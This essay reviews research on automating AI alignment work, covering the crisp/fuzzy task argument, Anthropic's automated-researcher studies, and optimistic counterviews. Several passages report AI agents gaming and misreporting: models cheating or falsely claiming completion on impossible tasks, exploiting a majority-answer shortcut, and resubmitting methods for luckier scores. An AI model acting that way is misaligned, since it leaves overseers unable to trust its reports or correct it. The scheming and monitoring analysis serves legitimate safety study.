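An audit for unknown faults also has a one-sided check, since it can show that a fault exists but not that there are none. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. An auditor who read 30,000 conversations would still have a 5% chance of seeing nothing wrong, by the same arithmetic as for crash-free driving. Even this estimate assumes the model behaves the same way in audits as in real use, but models sometimes recognise a test.

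### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The most detailed argument that alignment will be harder to automate than capabilities research comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In May 2026, its researchers Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, considered a plan in which AI agents and people together study the next, more capable model. Their final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that this model is not scheming, meaning that it doesn't covertly pursue a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. Their argument is that honest mistakes could be enough to make the plan fail:

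1. Research consists of crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success. Fuzzy tasks lack them, so reasonable experts can disagree about the result.
2. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Nobody can easily define what a bus looks like, but anyone can tell whether a picture contains one. On other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, people make systematic mistakes.
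3. Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research. Someone who wants a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Someone who wants to know whether a model would cause serious harm if it could can't give it the opportunity and watch. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge what it implies.
4. Agents that learn from people's flawed judgments will repeat the flaws, and reviewers who share the flaws will miss them.
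5. The assessment combines many results that may be wrong for the same reason, and can therefore look far more certain than it is.

Many tasks that look crisp contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests a model has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. These choices affect the value of the results, even if all the code works.

#### Why reviewers would miss the errors

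People make mistakes in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Some will be unlike anything a person would do, such as when an agent might save a test for scheming under a filename from which the tested model can recognize the test. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and may one day rely on arguments that people can't follow.

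Training adds another problem because it removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 82 of the 100. Training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The agent now makes 19 errors, of which reviewers find about nine. The number they miss has fallen from 18 to about ten, but if they still believe they catch 82% of errors, they will think only about two remain.

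Current models misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. These cases are easy to catch because the developers know the tasks are impossible, but in real research nobody may know whether a task can be done.

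Other sciences also go wrong for long periods. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 persuaded them otherwise. Physicists could be wrong for decades without doing serious harm, but a company that relies on a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

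#### How a stack of good studies can mislead

The last step of the argument doesn't need any individual study to be badly done. Let $s$ be the probability, before any research, that a model is scheming. Suppose that each study always gives a reassuring result for a safe model, and wrongly gives one for a scheming model with probability $f$. There is also a probability $c$ that all the studies share a false assumption that makes them reassuring whatever the model is like. After $n$ reassuring studies, the probability that the model is scheming is

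$$\frac{s\,[c + (1-c) f^{n}]}{s\,[c + (1-c) f^{n}] + (1-s)}$$

With $s$ at 20% and $f$ at 30%, the results are:

| Reassuring studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

An assessor who treats ten studies with the same possible flaw as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 10,000, and ninety more such studies won't help. Research by AI is especially likely to have shared flaws, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. An assessor could rely on a few key studies instead, but if an agent chooses them, the assessor has to trust its choice.

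Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without measuring how often AI and human researchers make undetected errors. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a study of 12 models on 64 tasks, provides some relevant evidence. When the instructions stated every requirement, models completed 89.1% of software tasks but only 49.0% of research tasks. When the instructions left requirements out, the strongest models kept 56 to 81% of their full score on software and 30 to 66% on research. With four submissions and feedback, they reached 87% of the full score on software but only 57% on research. If an agent misses an unstated software requirement, something it can run usually fails, but if it leaves a control out of an experiment, the program still runs. This supports the claim about fuzzy tasks, but capabilities researchers need controls too, so it doesn't show that alignment research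 is worse off than capabilities research.

### Outcomes that nobody can safely observe

Charlie Griffin, who wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* for colleagues on the institute's alignment team, identifies an obstacle that does separate the two fields. Direct feedback measures the outcome people care about, but it can be dangerous to collect. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may be harmed before the result is known. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

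Capabilities researchers can usually get feedback that is fairly direct and fairly safe. A company that wants a more productive AI can start with benchmarks, then eventually give the AI real work and look at the profits. Mistakes may cost money or lead to lawsuits, but the company can usually try again. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a good document about company culture, has some effect on profit in the end. Griffin claims only that this way of getting feedback is safe, not that building more capable AI is.

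The most direct alignment experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the weights. Money eased the shortage of robot data, but it can't make that experiment safe. A larger safety budget would buy more tests, auditors and computing power, but these would all go toward substitutes for observing the real outcome. Driving is an intermediate case, since a crash can kill people but a company can limit where its cars go and learn from small accidents.

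Today's models fail in ways that do limited damage, and researchers learn from those failures; the incident with Hugging Face is an example. A defender of automated alignment could cite this, but someone still has to judge whether a lesson from a weaker model applies to a stronger one, which is a fuzzy task. Griffin thinks the prospects of automated alignment depend on finding tasks where the feedback is reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Anthropic has run two studies of tasks that might qualify.

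### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving AI agents an alignment problem with a numerical score. A weak model has to teach a stronger one, just as people may have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. If the teacher's accuracy is $w$, the student's accuracy after the lessons is $s$, and the student would reach $c$ with correct answers to learn from, the performance gap recovered is

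$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, or 800 hours in total, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000.

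This comparison favours the agents. The two people, working eight hours a day, had about 112 hours between them. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On maths problems, for instance, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheats they found.

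The methods worked less well elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second best scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could be chance. In the summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The production test was therefore a weak trial of the agents' best work. Anthropic also says the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success.

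#### Ten faults at once

The second study came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten known faults. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, invented facts, social bias and reward hacking, as well as giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each fault, the agents followed this procedure:

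1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

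A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40% rather than 57%. They also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

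Scores rose for all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In audits where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. The agents needed varied benchmarks, because methods they developed against only one didn't carry over.

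For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, since the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods are scored with some random error, the top score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, which is a more informative result.

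A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheats ended up in the reported results, though Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In the final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's audit score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This task is closer to real alignment work than fixing small models, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

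#### What people had already done

These results are good evidence against the view that alignment research as a whole must wait. They also fit both data claims. The ten faults have good checks because people have spent years deciding what counts as deception or sycophancy and writing tests for them. The agents also relied heavily on the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and when the researchers removed the literature review, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

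Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. If nobody has noticed a fault, the agents have nothing to optimise. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's more cautious title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

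### The optimists' case

Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, before either study came out. Despite the title, Leike was more optimistic than ever. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had often lied and cheated, and Leike had worried that more training would make this worse. Instead, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits in November 2025 than in May, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Simple changes to the training data had almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour.

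Leike argues that people only have to build a trustworthy AI that does alignment research as well as they do, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People could still read and understand its work. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard experiments and reading most of the test transcripts. Researchers had also found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong teaching, audits and attempts to break safety measures.

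Research taste might remain a problem, but Leike suggests that developers could train models on examples of good taste, or let them try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. Decisions that need taste also take only a small part of researchers' time, so automating everything else could still make research much faster.

A reply under the essay argues that shared mistakes are a bigger difficulty than speed. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake. People also can't check the fuzzy decisions separately, because they occur throughout the work, down to which results an agent plots. The objection seems right about repeated experiments, because repetition by the same model catches chance results but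 not an assumption that all the copies share.

Leike also concedes that the team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it spent much of 2025 on them. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labelled answers don't benefit from reasoning. If so, part of the problem is a lack of data, since the tasks that matter most have no labels. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes. Its graphs show intuitions rather than measurements, as the title indicates.

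#### Starting with experiments

A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a cautiously hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they look at a score. In normal science, they run experiments and test predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science under this definition because physicists could test its predictions.

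Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. AI could therefore automate experimental work first. Huge numbers of automated experimenters could then test ways of supervising AI, study how behaviour in one setting carries over to another, and look inside models to see what they are doing. This work would make it safer to automate conceptual research. Biology has many of the same evaluation problems as alignment research, and companies want AI to cure diseases, so they also have a financial incentive to solve those problems.

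Carlsmith raises some of the best objections. AI might automate capabilities research long before biology, which would leave little time to use what biologists learn. Mistakes in other sciences usually do less harm than mistakes in alignment. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work, few experts to give feedback and lasting disagreement about which existing work is good. This last objection is the demonstration claim applied to safety, and Carlsmith offers no special solution beyond doing the work needed to get around the problem.

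Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much conceptual work an early safety assessment needs. He accepts that somebody has to combine the evidence into one judgment, but thinks people may be able to do this for the first automated researchers without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining the evidence one of the most error-prone steps. Their argument is stronger where an assessment may have left something out, because a person can examine a gap in the evidence that an AI points out but can't easily check its claim that there are none.

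### Creating data for safety work

If safety work lacks checks and examples, people can try to make some, for example by planting faults. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The first team knows where the errors are, so each error is a labelled case for training or testing reviewers.

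Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, along with 40 natural ones. If they catch both kinds equally well, there were 50 natural errors, and 10 remain. But people can only plant the kinds of errors they can think of, so natural errors may be harder to find. If reviewers catch only 40% of them, there were 100, and 60 remain. Planting errors is therefore a good way to compare two methods of review, but it is risky to rely on it to certify that research is sound.

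Finished research provides more natural cases. Whether an idea is worth a year's work is a fuzzy question at the start of a project, but people often know the answer by the end. Developers can give a model the notes from a project that finished after its training data ended, then check whether it makes good decisions about what to do next. Researchers can also use questions that are hard for a novice but easy for an expert. The expert's answer provides the label, and researchers can measure whether a supervision method helps novices reach it. Neither source contains problems too hard for every human expert, which matter most for very capable models.

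#### Splitting fuzzy tasks

Several methods try to divide a fuzzy task into parts that people can check. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach a single point that decides the matter, and a person judges that point. This can work if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with dividing an assessment into parts. First, some parts remain fuzzy. An assessor might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model with a deliberate fault reveals about the next large one, and experts could disagree. Second, existing methods for combining the answers don't account for answers that are uncertain for the same reason. An assessor who judged twenty such studies correctly would still reach the wrong total by treating them as independent.

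One proposal is to turn part of this problem into a crisp task. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it showed. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would be the score. People would then have much less to read. But a perfect score would show only that the new studies matched the old ones, including any mistakes in them.

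#### Collecting records early

Safety researchers can also start keeping better records now. Wen and colleagues note that automated researchers record every failure by default and that later models could learn from these logs. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered fault into a full test. They also suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults using only what people knew about earlier generations.

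Timing matters most for records of judgment, because nobody can collect a prediction once the result is known. Records of the most important decisions will still be scarce, however early collection starts. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and wants evidence that its safety assessments miss a serious fault less than 5% of the time. It would need about 60 releases in a row without a serious fault, which would take ten years. Records of smaller predictions build up much faster. For instance, assessors could predict how often each model will mislead users in its first month, and compare thousands of such forecasts with what happens. It would still be uncertain how well skill at these forecasts carries over to the final decision.

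### How far oversight is likely to lag

Oversight work as a whole will probably be automated later than capabilities research, but the lag will vary widely by task. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) gives estimates for several kinds of work. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. Mathematical and theoretical work might follow comparable work in machine learning by 6 to 12 months. Africa expected AI to make researchers perhaps twice as productive at turning a vague worry into a precise question, with no larger change within 18 months. Deciding which research matters would be automated last. Africa calls the measurements behind the productivity estimate thin, and AI has since made more progress in mathematics than the forecast for mathematical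 work suggests.

The August study supports the short end of these estimates for measured faults. Putting the evidence together gives a rough forecast:

| Work | Likely lag behind capabilities work of similar length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for known faults | Little or none | Automatic scores already exist |
| Devising methods to fix measured faults | Little for faults that appear quickly, months for those that appear only in long tasks | Each experiment takes longer |
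| Reviewing output | Little for code with good tests, growing as the work gets harder to follow | Reviewers can't confirm what they don't understand |
| Auditing for hidden faults | Perhaps six months to a year | A clean result is weak evidence |
| Judging whether a system is safe to deploy | At least one to two years, with no reliable upper limit | Few past cases, shared errors and outcomes that are unsafe to observe |

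*The lags are judgments, not measurements.*

The lag in devising methods could grow as models take on longer tasks. If each training run takes 30 minutes, five agents can test 150 methods in 15 hours. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, the same 150 tests take 90 days, and a fault that appears in only 1% of runs takes many more days. Chen and colleagues list this problem among their main concerns, and expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Capabilities researchers also wait for long experiments, but they usually learn something from each one, whereas researchers looking for a rare fault find nothing in most runs.

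The estimate for deployment decisions is the least certain. General ability could carry over to them, as it did to unfamiliar programming languages, so AI might become a good judge of safety without special training, but people would have trouble recognising this. A company can give a coding agent more freedom as its programs keep working, but it has no similar record to justify trusting an agent's safety assessments. AI may therefore be able to make these judgments well some time before anyone has good reason to rely on them.

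Faster capabilities research makes a delay in safety work more serious. If models improve twice as fast, a one-year delay lets them make what used to be two years of progress before safety work catches up. Developers can prevent this by waiting, and Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if automating alignment research succeeds.
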